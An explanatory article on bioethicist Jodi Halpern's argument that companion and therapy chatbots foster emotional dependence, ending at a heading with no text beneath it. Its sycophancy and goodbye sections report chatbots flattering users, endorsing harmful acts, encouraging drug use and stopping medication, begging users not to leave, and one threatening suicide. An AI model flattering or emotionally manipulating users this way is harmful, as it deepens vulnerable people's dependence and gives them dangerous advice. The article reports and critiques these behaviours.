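# Jodi Halpern's argument that companion and therapy chatbots foster dependence

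## Who is Jodi Halpern, and what does she claim about chatbots?

Jodi Halpern is a psychiatrist and bioethicist at the University of California, Berkeley, who has studied empathy for about thirty years. She often criticizes chatbots that act as though they care about their users by professing concern or even love, or by responding warmly to confessions of depression or grief. Halpern argues that this simulated care leads people to rely on chatbots emotionally, that the companies selling them have a commercial incentive to increase that reliance, and that it detracts from relationships with other people. She has advised the California Senate on regulating such products.

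The share of young people who ask AI chatbots for mental health advice rose from about one in eight to about one in five in a single year, according to a *JAMA Pediatrics* study reported in *Teens Are Turning to Chatbots for Mental Health Help* (2026), a commentary from the American policy research organisation RAND. This increase is weak evidence of how much they rely on chatbots, since a person who asks one question about sleep and a person who talks to a bot every night could both count. Figures for chatbots that people treat as friends or partners are less clear. In a 2024 interview with the mental health podcast Depresh Mode, Halpern mentioned as many as 100 million accounts, but said nobody had been able to explain to her how many people that meant.

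### Career

Halpern has an MD and a PhD in philosophy from Yale, according to DLD's conference biography, *Jodi Halpern*. Her first book, *From Detached Concern to Empathy*, criticized the ideal of the doctor who cares about patients from an emotional distance. The Guggenheim Foundation's fellow profile, *Jodi Halpern*, describes her alternative as "engaged curiosity" and credits it with a wave of change in medical education. She now calls it empathic curiosity, meaning an emotionally engaged interest in another person's distinct perspective. She also studies affective forecasting, which is how people predict their own future feelings, and how well those predictions serve patients choosing a treatment.

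Her interest in technology grew out of this work. She leads a Berkeley group on the ethics and regulation of new technologies, including gene editing. She also co-founded the university's Kavli Center for Ethics, Science, and the Public, which opened in 2022 and trains young scientists to think about the social effects of their research. The Kavli Foundation's *Bioethicist Jodi Halpern Joins Computer Scientist Stuart Russell as Co-Director of Kavli* announced her later appointment as co-director with Russell. Her next planned book, *Engineering Empathy*, is about AI and therapeutic relationships, according to *Jodi Halpern*, a profile from the writers' residency Mesa Refuge.

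Halpern supports using AI in medicine but objects to software that takes the emotional place of a person. On Depresh Mode, she welcomed systems that take over medical record-keeping, because doctors spend an average of two and a half hours an evening catching up on records, which contributes to burnout. She also expects AI to help with diagnosis and speed up research into disease, including mental illness.

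### Companion chatbots, therapy chatbots and ELIZA

The debate involves two kinds of chatbot. A companion chatbot is one that a company offers, or a person uses, as a friend, partner or confidant. Replika and Character.AI are the best known. The psychologist Rose Guingrich said on Science Friday that companion chatbots differ from ChatGPT because their makers specifically aim to build something good at relationships and conversation. A therapy chatbot is one that a company offers, or a person uses, for mental health support, whether or not any regulator treats it as a health product. Woebot and Wysa are examples.

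In *La Inteligencia Artificial es mi psicólogo*, a January 2025 article in the Spanish newspaper *El País*, the journalist Rodrigo Santodomingo described trying one of each. Wysa coached him through standard therapeutic exercises in a neutral, rather rigid way, and a company director explained that the bot steers users back to its clinical tools whenever they stray. Pi, a conversational bot of the same type as Replika, speculated that low self-esteem might come from an unhealthy relationship with one's mother, and effusively told him it was delighted to support him.

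In practice the categories overlap. Michigan Public's *With therapy hard to get, people lean on AI for mental health* (2025), an NPR story by Windsor Johnston, describes Kristen Johansson, whose sessions went from $30 to $275 when her therapist of five years stopped taking insurance. Johansson now pays $20 a month for ChatGPT, a general-purpose product, and talks to it daily. When she wakes from a bad dream, she says of the chatbot, "she is right there to comfort me".

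Halpern sees the overlap between companion and therapy chatbots as partly a regulatory problem. Firms that call themselves mental health companies at least go through some official channels, whereas companion companies can disclaim any medical role. Yet she says companion companies advertise in Facebook groups for people with serious depression and anxiety. Santodomingo repeats this allegation but gives no evidence beyond Halpern's word.

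Halpern often refers to ELIZA, a text program that Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT released in 1966. ELIZA mostly repeated people's statements back to them, in the style of the psychotherapist Carl Rogers, who reflected his clients' words without judging them. People found it helpful even though it had no understanding of them. Halpern uses the example to concede that a modern language model can certainly comfort people, since such a crude program could, and she said on Depresh Mode that bots were already doing so. User satisfaction therefore does not settle the matter for her. She wants to know what kind of relief people get, what it leads to over the long term, and what they lose when a health system finds a bot cheaper than a clinician.

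She also relies on a distinction between two schools of therapy. Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) is a structured treatment that changes thoughts and habits through exercises, many of which patients do alone between sessions. Halpern gives the example of someone with social anxiety, who might practise talking to a barista and work up to harder conversations. When she was training as a psychiatrist, such patients did not have to see her every week because they did much of the work in a journal.

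Psychodynamic therapy works through the patient's emotional relationship with the therapist. Patients come to depend on the therapist and redirect feelings from earlier relationships towards them, which clinicians call transference. Patient and therapist then try to understand what is happening. Dependence is part of the treatment, and a trained person is responsible for handling it. Halpern told NPR that chatbots can help with cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT) if they keep to evidence-based methods under strict ethical safeguards and in coordination with a human therapist, but she rejects bots that imitate the psychodynamic relationship.

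Miguel Bellosta Batalla, a psychoanalyst whom Santodomingo interviewed, thinks unplanned moments between two people can be decisive even in CBT. If he is right, a bot would be a weaker substitute there than Halpern's division implies. Johansson's nights with ChatGPT raise a different difficulty. She values the comfort it gives her, which is the kind of use Halpern warns about, but she turned to it only after she could no longer afford human therapy.

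### The argument in five steps

Halpern has never set out her case as a formal proof, but her interviews and statements fit together into a chain:

1. **Simulated care invites attachment.** A bot can tell its user "I care about you" or "I love you". Halpern says that this creates a false sense of intimacy, and that people form powerful attachments to a system which, on her view, feels nothing.
2. **Engagement optimisation deepens the attachment.** Companies often design their bots to maximise how much people use them, she says, and mental health comes second. The result is extra reassurance and validation, sometimes flirtation.
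3. **Vulnerable users are the most exposed.** She names children and teenagers, people with anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), and older adults with cognitive problems.
4. **Time with bots replaces time with people.** Users see less of family and friends, and they lose practice in the mutual curiosity that she regards as the basis of friendship and of democracy.
5. **Such products therefore need limits.** In 2024 she wanted rules on how companies advertise the bots, on the reward techniques they borrow from social media, and on their use with schoolchildren.

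The first four steps are factual claims, and some could be true while others are false. For example, people might grow attached to a bot whose maker has no interest in how long they use it, or depend on it heavily and still see their friends as often as before. The fifth step adds a value judgement, because a rule that protects a fragile minority may also take something useful from people like Johansson.

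Halpern also objects to how chatbots handle crises, an objection that would stand even if nobody became dependent. She told Depresh Mode that when users of companion chatbots brought up suicidal thoughts, the bot would give them a helpline number and the company would end the relationship. She imagined herself, as a psychiatrist, winning a depressed patient's trust and then ordering the patient out of her office at the first mention of suicide. Attachment makes this failure worse because the user loses a confidant during a crisis. She said the products might have improved, since she had not looked at them for three or four months. By 2025 she was describing a different failure, in which people told bots of suicidal intent and the bots did not flag it.

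### How her statements changed between 2024 and 2025

Halpern says she discussed the use of AI in mental health at Davos around 2017, on a panel with the historian Yuval Harari. Her recent public record consists mostly of interviews. In January 2024 *Greater Good*, a Berkeley magazine, republished her interview with the university's School of Public Health. Phuong (2025), in *Controversy grows over AI use in psychological counseling and therapy*, quotes her telling the university that she was "very concerned about having an AI bot replace a human" in therapy that rests on a vulnerable emotional relationship. *Mental Health's AI Revolution*, a Conversations on Health Care radio interview of 8 February 2024, covered the ethics of how companies market these services. She also joined a KQED panel, *How AI Could Transform Mental Health Care*, with the dean of Stanford's medical school, a Stanford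 psychologist and the founder of a health technology company.

The Depresh Mode interview of August 2024 is the fullest of these and also the most guarded. When asked how people behave with bots compared with human therapists, Halpern said there was "not that much known yet". She could point only to small studies from the companies themselves, including one that lasted two weeks, which found that patients will trust a bot and form an alliance with it. She wanted researchers to find out whether users abandoned by a bot went on to attempt suicide, and called the need for such work a public health emergency. When the host asked if therapy bots were a fad, she said that predicting the future is not research. She also complained that hype about technology produces unrealistic hopes and nightmares, and that both keep the public out of the decisions.

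She was firmer about advertising. She recalled telling the *Washington Post* that a mental health company should not describe its tool as "powered by empathy", and said the company then removed the phrase. She did not name the company, but Santodomingo reports that Woebot advertised its empathy until Halpern and others objected in the *Post* and elsewhere.

By January 2025, Halpern was stating her moral objection bluntly. In Santodomingo's *El País* article that month, she said that creating emotional intimacy by having a machine simulate empathy or compassion "es manipular a la gente" (is manipulating people). Two months later, Phuong reported the remark in English but softened it to something that "could be considered a form of manipulation".

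In an NPR story of 30 September 2025, Halpern made her most widely repeated comment about the bots: "They're products, not professionals." She now spoke of tragic outcomes that had already happened, including children's suicides. She also said that many people hide their chatbot use from their therapists because they fear judgement. A therapist who does not know about the bot cannot help the patient make sense of the attachment, or notice when the bot's advice conflicts with their own.

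Two weeks later, on 13 October, California's governor approved SB 243, a law on companion chatbots. The office of Senator Steve Padilla, the bill's sponsor, included a statement from Halpern in its press release, *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*. She said that companies' techniques for increasing engagement were "creating dependency and even addiction in children, youth and other vulnerable populations".

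Halpern became more confident between the two quotations, but the change is smaller than they suggest side by side. In 2024 she already held that validation is "somewhat addictive in itself" and that techniques from social media would make it more so. She was then predicting what those techniques would do, and in 2025 she said they were doing it. The occasions also differed, since a long conversation with a podcast host leaves much more room for doubt than a statement for a senator's press release on the day of a signing.

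By the time of Halpern's statement, the mother of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who killed himself after forming a romantic attachment to a chatbot, had sued the company that made it. A second case, involving the Californian teenager Adam Raine, concerned ChatGPT, and the Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into seven companies. Halpern's statement draws on lawsuits, reports of deaths and serious harm, and accounts of what companies do to keep people engaged. Such cases can show that something has gone badly wrong for particular people, but not how common dependence is or how often a chatbot caused the harm. The only body of research she calls solid is about social media. She remained somewhat cautious when comparing the two technologies, saying only that companion chatbots "appear to be" as addictive as social media or more so. She also repeated her earlier demand for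 data and spoke of a public health obligation to monitor the products for harmful outcomes, above all suicidal acts.

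## Why would simulated care make people dependent?

Halpern worked out her objection to simulated care before ChatGPT existed. *In principle obstacles for empathic AI* (Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather, 2021) argued that no AI system could provide the empathy patients need from doctors and nurses, and that faster computers or better design would not help. The paper explains why Halpern thinks a bot's declarations of care are false. It does not discuss dependence, but her later account of dependence builds on this explanation.

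### Why she thinks a chatbot cannot empathise

Psychologists usually divide empathy into three parts. Cognitive empathy means recognising what another person feels, emotional empathy means feeling something in response, and motivational empathy means wanting to help. Montemayor and colleagues grant that AI may become very good at the cognitive part. They point out that psychopaths are good at it too, and can use it to manipulate people.

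The authors argue that a good clinician also lets her own emotional response guide her in imagining what a particular moment feels like to a particular patient. Halpern distinguishes this from imagining how you would feel in the patient's place. A doctor who would take a cancer diagnosis calmly learns little about a terrified patient by imagining how she would react herself.

The argument draws on studies that link this kind of attention to better care. Patients often begin with a hint, such as anxiously mentioning a recurring headache, and tell the rest only if the doctor seems to notice their worry. They are more likely to follow a treatment if they trust the doctor, and they trust doctors who seem genuinely worried about them. Cancer patients who felt their doctor empathised with them looked for treatment and support groups more actively.

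The authors argue that AI cannot do this because people do not empathise by inference. A person's emotional response to someone else comes by itself and directs attention to what matters. People do not look at a face, recall how they felt when they last made that face, and conclude that the other person must feel the same. The argument borrows from Wittgenstein, who pointed out that people do not infer their own sadness from the way their head is hanging. The authors say AI systems can only infer, by applying general patterns to data about a patient. A system may still produce what a caring person would have said, but only by accident, since it has no intention to help.

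The claim that a chatbot's helpful replies are accidental is the weakest part of this argument. A company can train a chatbot on many helpful replies, which makes the bot's own helpful replies no more accidental than a thermometer's correct readings, though the replies may still not be empathy.

Halpern has also given different accounts of the role of consciousness in empathy. In 2021 she and her co-authors wrote that empathy requires no special felt experience, only emotional engagement and attention directed at the other person. They added that even a conscious computer would not be empathic, because it would lack the social and emotional motives behind that attention. On Depresh Mode in 2024, she said more simply that empathy requires sentience and the ability to feel emotions, and that nobody can say current AI has either. The 2024 account leaves open the possibility that a future machine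 with feelings could empathize, which the 2021 argument rules out.

Other researchers question Halpern's standard for empathy. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* (2026), the protocol for a research review, notes that health care usually defines empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that to them. A chatbot could plausibly do both. Halpern has opposed such a detached definition throughout her career, and further studies of chatbots are unlikely to settle a disagreement about what empathy is.

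A more awkward problem for Halpern is that the benefits she cites depend on what patients perceive. Montemayor and colleagues themselves say that patients have to feel that someone is paying attention and worrying about them. A convincing chatbot might produce that feeling, along with better disclosure and adherence. Montemayor and colleagues call this simulation "empathy*" and object to it largely on moral grounds. They say it deceives people with dementia who take it for real, and triggers social responses in the listener when nobody is there to warrant them. They also fear that if health systems call it empathy, patients will learn to expect less from human staff. They doubt that patients who know they are talking to software would get the same clinical benefits, but say researchers need to test this.

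Shteynberg, Halpern and eight colleagues, including Montemayor and Fairweather, posed the question in the title of their 2024 letter in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, *Does it matter if empathic AI has no empathy?* A thought experiment from 1974 by the philosopher Robert Nozick suggests one answer. He imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted while they believed it was real. He expected most people to refuse to plug in, because they want to have friends and do things, not just feel as if they do. Someone who feels cared for by a chatbot is in a similar position to someone plugged into the machine, because they have the feeling without anyone actually caring for them.

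The comparison to Nozick's experience machine shows that a satisfied user may still be missing something. But users of companion chatbots usually know what they are talking to and can log off, whereas people in the machine have forgotten they are in it. Nozick's argument is also about what people value, and it gives no reason to expect that someone who plugged in would find it hard to leave.

Halpern's model of empathic curiosity also requires interest to run both ways. She told Depresh Mode that everyone is "a world you don't already know", and that in a relationship two beings with feelings find out about each other. A user can ask Replika how its day went, but they learn nothing about anyone from the answer. So even if a bot's attention to the user were flawless, the user would get no practice in being curious about somebody else. *The Fundamental Fallacy of “Empathic AI”*, an article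 in the *Hastings Center Report*, draws on Hegel to reach a similar conclusion. It argues that patients are entitled to expect mutual recognition from a clinician, which a chatbot cannot provide because it cannot recognise anyone.

### From false intimacy to dependence

Halpern has explained mostly in interviews why people would become dependent on chatbots. A bot asks intimate questions, listens for as long as the user likes and says it cares. Some people find it easier to tell a bot things they would be ashamed to tell a person, so they may confide in it more than in anyone they know. They come to trust it and go back to it for comfort. But they aren't confiding in anyone with a therapist's training or duties, and Halpern told NPR that HIPAA, the American law on the privacy of health records, does not bind the companies.

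Labeling a chatbot as software may not prevent dependence. Impact Ethics' *Empathy-Simulating Chatbots* (2026) describes people who know they are talking to a bot, still believe it understands them, and may come to rely on it too much. Character.AI users can also create characters and present them as therapists. Consumer Federation of America's *No license required* (2026) reports on conversations with five of the site's most popular "therapist" and "psychiatrist" characters. The role encourages people to trust the character as they would a clinician, although no clinician is involved.

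Halpern considers psychodynamic therapy by bot the most dangerous case because of transference. Someone whose father was unreliable, for example, might expect the therapist to let them down too, and test this with late-night calls or demands for reassurance. Instead of simply giving the reassurance, a therapist learns to notice the pattern, keep to agreed limits, and help the patient see where the expectation comes from. A companion chatbot generally gives reassurance at any hour, so the patient can repeat the old pattern indefinitely without examining it.

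Others share this worry. *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care*, a review of 101 articles, cites Fiske and colleagues' argument that patients are vulnerable with chatbots because the software cannot deal with transference. The sociologist Sherry Turkle writes in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* that studies may show that talking to a machine reduces loneliness, but therapists are often trying to build an inner capacity for relationships and resilience. Dependence on a therapist is tolerable partly because the treatment aims to end it.

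The missing duties matter most when a bot fails a user in a crisis. Halpern compared some companion companies to a psychiatrist throwing out a suicidal patient. Those companies gave users a helpline number but not what clinicians call a warm handoff, in which one carer personally passes a patient to the next.

It is unclear whether companies still cut such users off, but in a more recent case the conversation continued. Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) tells the story of Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide in February 2025. She had confided for months in a ChatGPT "therapist" called Harry, in a conversation that ran to nearly 1,800 pages. Her family, her best friend and her human therapist did not know how bad things were, and what she disclosed to the chatbot never reached anyone who could act on it. A human therapist would have had to keep her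 trust while bringing other people in, which is hard to do. In Psychiatric Times (2025), a Dr Whiteside suggested that a chatbot should first judge how urgent the danger is, and that chatbot companies should help pay for crisis services so that people are ready to take over directly.

Halpern applies the same reasoning to restrictions she supports. In autumn 2025, Character.AI announced it would bar under-18s from chatting with its bots. According to KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*, she welcomed the ban but warned that some children might feel like "their best friend just died". She asked California's public health department to alert parents. The company had reduced the permitted hours before the cut-off and pointed users to other support, but Robbie Torney of the nonprofit Common Sense Media wanted a more gradual withdrawal. If Halpern is right about the attachments,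 removing a bot carries its own risks, so a regulator cannot simply switch the products off.

### What she accepts

Halpern does not object to a chatbot that helps someone with a task and does not pretend to be anyone, so she accepts bots for CBT exercises, in which people with anxiety gradually face the thoughts and situations they fear until the fear subsides. The NPR story that features Johansson also describes less formal practice by Kevin Lynch, a 71-year-old who froze up in arguments with his wife. He gave ChatGPT examples of conversations that had gone badly and practised saying things differently. Sometimes the bot answered in a frustrated tone, as his wife might, and softened when he slowed down. He says he can now do the same in real conversations. No therapist supervised him, so his use of the bot does not meet Halpern's conditions, but he was practising for a relationship with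 a person.

She also likes the idea of a smart journal, a chatbot that companies present as a tool for self-reflection. The 2021 paper already allowed for this, provided that nobody called it empathy, and suggested "AI feedback on emotions" as a more honest name. Halpern said on Depresh Mode that companies could also describe it as a way to develop empathy for yourself. She would let schools use it between a child's sessions with a human therapist, but not in place of the therapist.

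Halpern therefore argues that companies should not tell people that a bot cares about them or loves them, which she regards as false advertising. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, goes further in *We mustn't let AI hack our empathy circuits*, asking developers to make their systems actively dispel any impression of being sentient. Under Halpern's advertising rule, a company could remove the word "empathy" from its website while its bot went on telling users that it loved them. The rule would have to cover the bot's replies as well to have much effect on attachment.

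Technique and relationship are also hard to separate. In *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy*, Rubin, Arnon and colleagues (2024) broadly agree with Halpern that AI is better suited to teaching coping skills than to meeting a need for human connection. But they note that the working alliance, which includes both agreement on goals and methods and the warmth between patient and therapist, predicts results in every form of psychotherapy, including CBT. Patients may also misjudge what they need and ask for practical tools when they mainly want someone to care. A bot that is good at CBT may therefore need to be somewhat likeable, and some of its users will want more than exercises.

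### The Therabot trial

The best test of this so far is a trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth College. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and their colleagues recruited 210 adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms. The participants had major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, and were randomly assigned to use Therabot or go on a waiting list. According to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), 106 people used Therabot.

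Therabot's users improved more than people on the waiting list in all three conditions, according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025). In *Therabot Trial Demonstrates Promising Mental Health Benefits in First AI Therapy Study*, Landes reports that depression symptoms fell by up to 51%. Users also reported that they could trust Therabot and communicate with it about as well as they could with a mental health professional.

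This gives Halpern's argument some support. Therabot uses evidence-based methods, and its makers tested it before putting it on general sale. They contrast it with companion chatbots much as she does, writing that such bots can be highly engaging but that nobody has trained or evaluated them for treating clinical symptoms.

The bond between users and Therabot is harder to reconcile with Halpern's argument. The researchers wanted to combine proven techniques with the "nonspecific factors" that contribute to good results in psychotherapy, a term that usually includes warmth and trust, so they did not try to minimize the bond. If it helped people get better, then some simulated care may belong in the kind of treatment she accepts. The trial cannot show whether it did, because it compared Therabot with a waiting list, which offers neither exercises nor company. Lower symptom scores and high trust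 also don't show how users would have felt if they had lost access to the bot.

### Is artificial empathy worth having anyway?

In February 2024, Inzlicht, Cameron, Jason D'Cruz and Paul Bloom made the case for simulated empathy in *In praise of empathic AI*. They do not claim that AI feels anything, and ask only what expressions of empathy do for the people who receive them. People tire of empathy, avoid giving it to strangers and favour their own group. When the researchers tested ChatGPT with prompts based on classic experiments, it showed none of these tendencies. They also cite research in which people who confided in a chatbot felt as good afterwards as people who confided in a person.

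Much of the other evidence for artificial empathy comes from third parties who rate written replies. Howick (2025), in *AI is beating doctors at empathy*, describes a review of 15 such comparisons, in which AI scored higher than health professionals. The raters were not distressed patients, and they did not know which replies AI had written. Rubin and colleagues point out that people who know or believe that AI was involved can find the same kind of reply less authentic and less trustworthy. This weakens the case for artificial empathy. It also weakens Halpern's argument, because people who discount a bot's sympathy should be less likely to get attached to it.

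Inzlicht and colleagues concede several of Halpern's points. They call it manipulative to hide from users that the empathy comes from a machine. They also worry that people who get used to a bot's tireless sympathy will find human sympathy disappointing, which could worsen the loneliness that the bots might otherwise relieve. Their remaining disagreement with Halpern is largely about how the harms compare with the benefits. Someone like Kristen Johansson, who had lost her therapist, may have had very little sympathy available without a chatbot.

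Tagesson and Stenseke (2024), in *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, argue that people's rejection of artificial empathy when they learn its source is not a reason to rule it out, because attitudes can change. They are mainly responding to the psychologist Anat Perry, who co-signed the 2024 letter with Halpern. In one experiment, people led to expect a caring AI found it more empathetic than people led to expect a manipulative or neutral one. Tagesson and Stenseke also envisage personalised systems that treat one user as more important than anybody else.

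They allow that AI may never share feelings and that there may be obstacles in principle to full artificial empathy, so they do not refute most of the 2021 argument. Their personalised system would also alarm Halpern more than present chatbots do. They cite people's strong feelings for AI companions as a sign that users will come to accept the care as genuine, while she thinks the harm begins with those feelings.

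### What the missing empathy does and does not explain

Even if Halpern is right that chatbots have no empathy, that doesn't show that simulated empathy makes people dependent. Patients in psychodynamic therapy come to depend on therapists whose empathy is real, and gamblers get hooked on slot machines that express no sympathy. A chatbot that did have feelings might be even harder to give up.

Things other than declarations of care could also plausibly cause dependence. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, the psychologist Desmond Ong describes the appeal of texting an AI at 2 a.m. and having it stay for as long as he needs. Johansson likewise values a listener who never hurries her. Price and validation may also matter. If people become dependent mainly because a bot is always available, a smart journal could have the same effect, and stricter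 advertising standards would do little to prevent it.

Researchers could test this directly by giving two groups the same CBT exercises through the same chatbot, having it express affection to only one group, and taking the chatbot away from both after a few months. If Halpern is right about simulated care, the group that received affection should find losing the chatbot harder.

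## Are companion chatbots built to hook users as social media does?

On the podcast Depresh Mode in 2024, Halpern called for three rules. The most important, she said, would stop companies from building irregular rewards into companion and therapy chatbots. These rewards come at unpredictable intervals, which makes people keep doing whatever produces them. She believes that social media companies use them to hook people, and that chatbot companies could do the same.

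### How irregular rewards work

Two slot machines could each pay out on a tenth of all pulls, one on every tenth pull and the other at random. After a win on the first machine, the player knows that the next nine pulls will lose, so it is a good moment to walk away. Ten losses in a row show that the machine has broken. On the random machine, every pull has the same one-in-ten chance of winning, so there is never an obvious moment to stop. Twenty pulls in a row will all lose about one time in eight, so even a long losing run doesn't show that the machine has stopped paying.

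The psychologist B. F. Skinner studied this effect in animals in the 1950s. According to Quartz, he found that mice began pressing a lever compulsively when it gave them a treat only some of the time. Halpern says that irregular rewards release dopamine, and that most social media works like Las Vegas slot machines. She thinks validation is already somewhat addictive, so she expects that a chatbot that also used irregular rewards would take up time people now spend with family and friends.

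Her example was Instagram, which she said saves up likes and releases them in irregular bunches so that people check more often. This claim goes back to a January 2018 article in *The Globe and Mail*, which quoted Matt Mayberry, who worked at Dopamine Labs, a Californian startup. He said Instagram held back likes from certain users who did not open the app often enough, hoping that they would be disappointed and check again.

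Mike Krieger, Instagram's chief technology officer, denied the allegation. The web page *Does Instagram withhold likes to increase usage* quotes his reply on Twitter that technical delays might hold likes up, "but not intentionally so", and that the company tried to send notifications promptly without sending too many. Mayberry did not work for Instagram, and the only support he gave was that everyone in the industry knew. Halpern presented this disputed allegation as fact and widened it from certain users to users in general.

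Her general point can hold without it. Likes arrive unpredictably whether or not a company holds them back, because they depend on when other people look at their phones. Quartz also quotes Sean Parker, a former president of Facebook, who called the like button a "little dopamine hit" and said the site exploited a vulnerability in human psychology.

### Do chatbots give irregular rewards?

A chatbot answers every message, usually kindly, so its validation is not in itself an irregular reward. In 2024, Halpern wanted to stop companies from adding irregular rewards to a product that people already found hard to resist. She did not claim that the validation itself was irregular.

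Some features do come closer to the slot machine, because they give users pleasant surprises they cannot predict. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243* (2025), an analysis of the companion chatbot bill, describes bots that send messages such as "I miss you" to users who have stopped writing. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, a study of young adults with AI partners, Chen and Hiniker (2026) report that one woman's companion would suddenly bring up a small detail she had mentioned days before, which she took as a sign that he had really remembered. But neither source shows that a company timed these surprises to be unpredictable.

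Social media companies sell advertising, so they earn more the longer people stay. Many companion apps instead charge a subscription of $10 to $20 a month, and Replika makes users pay before a bot can be their partner or spouse. A subscription company needs customers to renew, but longer conversations earn it nothing extra and add to its computing costs. It therefore has a strong reason to encourage attachment and a weaker one to maximise hours. This difference may be shrinking. In *From Bans to Recalls*, a Brookings Institution policy brief, the law professor Gaia Bernstein (2026) writes that chatbot companies are increasingly turning to advertising.

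### Flattery

Halpern objects to the irregular rewards in engagement optimisation, and she also thinks it leads bots to tell vulnerable people what they want to hear. Researchers call a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user sycophancy.

The best-known experiments on AI sycophancy are by Myra Cheng and her colleagues at Stanford, published in *Science* in March 2026. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), AI answers endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than ordinary people's answers did. If people endorsed such behaviour in 40 cases out of 100, the AI would endorse it in about 60. A single conversation with a sycophantic AI also left participants more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair a quarrel. Yet users trusted such systems more and were more eager to use them again.

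These results support Halpern's claim that validation brings people back. They do not show emotional dependence, in the sense of distress when the bot is gone or difficulty cutting down, because people can want to return to something they enjoy without depending on it.

A small test by the Consumer Federation of America shows how sycophancy can change a "therapist" character's advice over a long conversation. At first, the bots discouraged the test user from stopping medication abruptly. But two later supported tapering off antidepressants under the chatbot's supervision and supplied a personal plan, and one urged the user to ignore the doctor.

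It is less clear that companies intend this. Developers commonly adjust a language model after its initial training by using people's ratings of its answers. People tend to rate agreement highly, so the model learns to agree, even if its developers didn't intend that. The Assembly committee describes an experiment on what happens when developers optimise a model for user feedback. Researchers presented a chatbot with "Pedro", a taxi driver who was trying to give up methamphetamine but was tempted to use it to stay alert at work. The chatbot told him, "Go ahead, take that small hit, and you'll be fine."

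OpenAI had a similar problem in 2025, when it withdrew part of an update to its GPT-4o model four days after release because the model had become too flattering. A company trying to maximize flattery would have had little reason to do that. But the Stanford researchers point out that the same feature causes the harm and drives engagement, so companies have a commercial reason to tolerate sycophancy they never planned. Halpern's description of deliberate technique fits the "I miss you" messages better than it fits flattery.

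### Bots that resist a goodbye

A chatbot that tries to stop a user from leaving looks more like something designed to hold on to people. Bernstein quotes one bot's reply to a user who is leaving, "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" The example comes from *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, a 2025 Harvard Business School paper by Julian De Freitas and colleagues.

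Chen and Hiniker examined such behaviour in more detail. They spent roughly an hour interviewing each of 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI between the ages of about 18 and 25. Thirteen then took part in a diary study and shared screenshots of their chats, so the researchers had the bots' words as well as the users' memories of them.

The bots often ended their replies with a question. When one participant told his companion that her words had cheered him up, she immediately asked him to say more about the feeling. When another mentioned that he was tired of studying, his companion asked whether he would stop talking to her once his life improved, and he ended up reassuring her. A woman had decided to delete her app after an exam, but the farewell conversation gave her second thoughts. In the most extreme case, a companion threatened suicide when the user tried to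 break up with him.

Chen and Hiniker call these "Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns", designs that benefit the product by exploiting people's impulse to look after a relationship. The chats are evidence that the behaviour occurs, but not of who caused it. Another user had created the companion that threatened suicide, basing it on a mentally ill character in a book. Several participants were in relationships with general-purpose products such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model trained on human writing may beg a lover to stay because lovers in fiction do. The researchers also recruited some participants by contacting people who had posted online about their AI relationships, so the study is weak evidence of how common such scenes are.

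Whether a company planned the plea or failed to remove it may make no difference to the user, but it matters a good deal for regulation, because a ban on deliberate manipulation would miss much of what Chen and Hiniker found.

### Her argument for SB 243

In an October 2025 statement on SB 243 for Senator Steve Padilla's office, Halpern said there was solid evidence that social media addiction had significantly raised the risk of suicide among minors. Since companion chatbots appear to be at least as addictive, she concluded, there is a public health obligation to protect vulnerable people and monitor the products.

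"Solid" is too strong for the first premise. Bernstein, who shares Halpern's alarm, cites reports by the US Surgeon General, the World Health Organization and the American Psychological Association that associate social media, gaming and addictive design with depression and suicidal thoughts in children. She also acknowledges that scientists are still debating the evidence, and that the WHO noted earlier studies in which intense use was not necessarily associated with poor health and could even be beneficial. An association can arise because phones make teenagers unhappy or because unhappy teenagers turn to their phones. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and YouTube liable for addicting a girl and harming her, but one girl's case cannot establish what happened to suicide risk across a population.

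The second premise has less evidence behind it. The Assembly committee cites a statistics website's figure that Character.AI's users spend around two hours a day on it, which is comparable to TikTok. But long use is not the same as addiction, and an average for one popular app is weak evidence about companion chatbots in general. ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), a report from a technology policy think tank, rejects the word "addiction" for chatbot use as scientifically and medically inaccurate. That goes further than the evidence requires, since people can struggle to give up a product whether or not doctors recognise the habit as a disorder. Still, supporting Halpern's comparison would require a study that measured chatbot and social media habits in the same way.

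Her argument also assumes that chatbots would do harm in the same way as social media. If social media hurts teenagers mainly through bullying or comparison with their peers, a chatbot could be just as addictive but less dangerous. It could also be more dangerous for reasons unrelated to addiction. *Nation’s Strongest Chatbot Protections for Children Advance in California Legislature*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla, cites court filings showing that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times in its conversations with Adam Raine, far more often than he did. A chatbot that fails in this way could harm even someone who doesn't use it habitually.

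Her conclusion can hold without proof of either premise. Monitoring makes most sense when nobody yet knows how large a danger is, and the reports of deaths are reason enough to start. Protective measures are harder to justify as a group because some burden users far more than others. Little evidence is needed to justify a reminder to take a break, but much more is needed for a ban that takes away a lonely teenager's confidant. American law can also require a stronger justification than precaution. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that parts of SB 243 restricted speech, so the state would have to show a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule. It doubted that chatbot addiction was serious enough to justify restricting what all users, especially adults, could experience.

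### What became of the ban on irregular rewards

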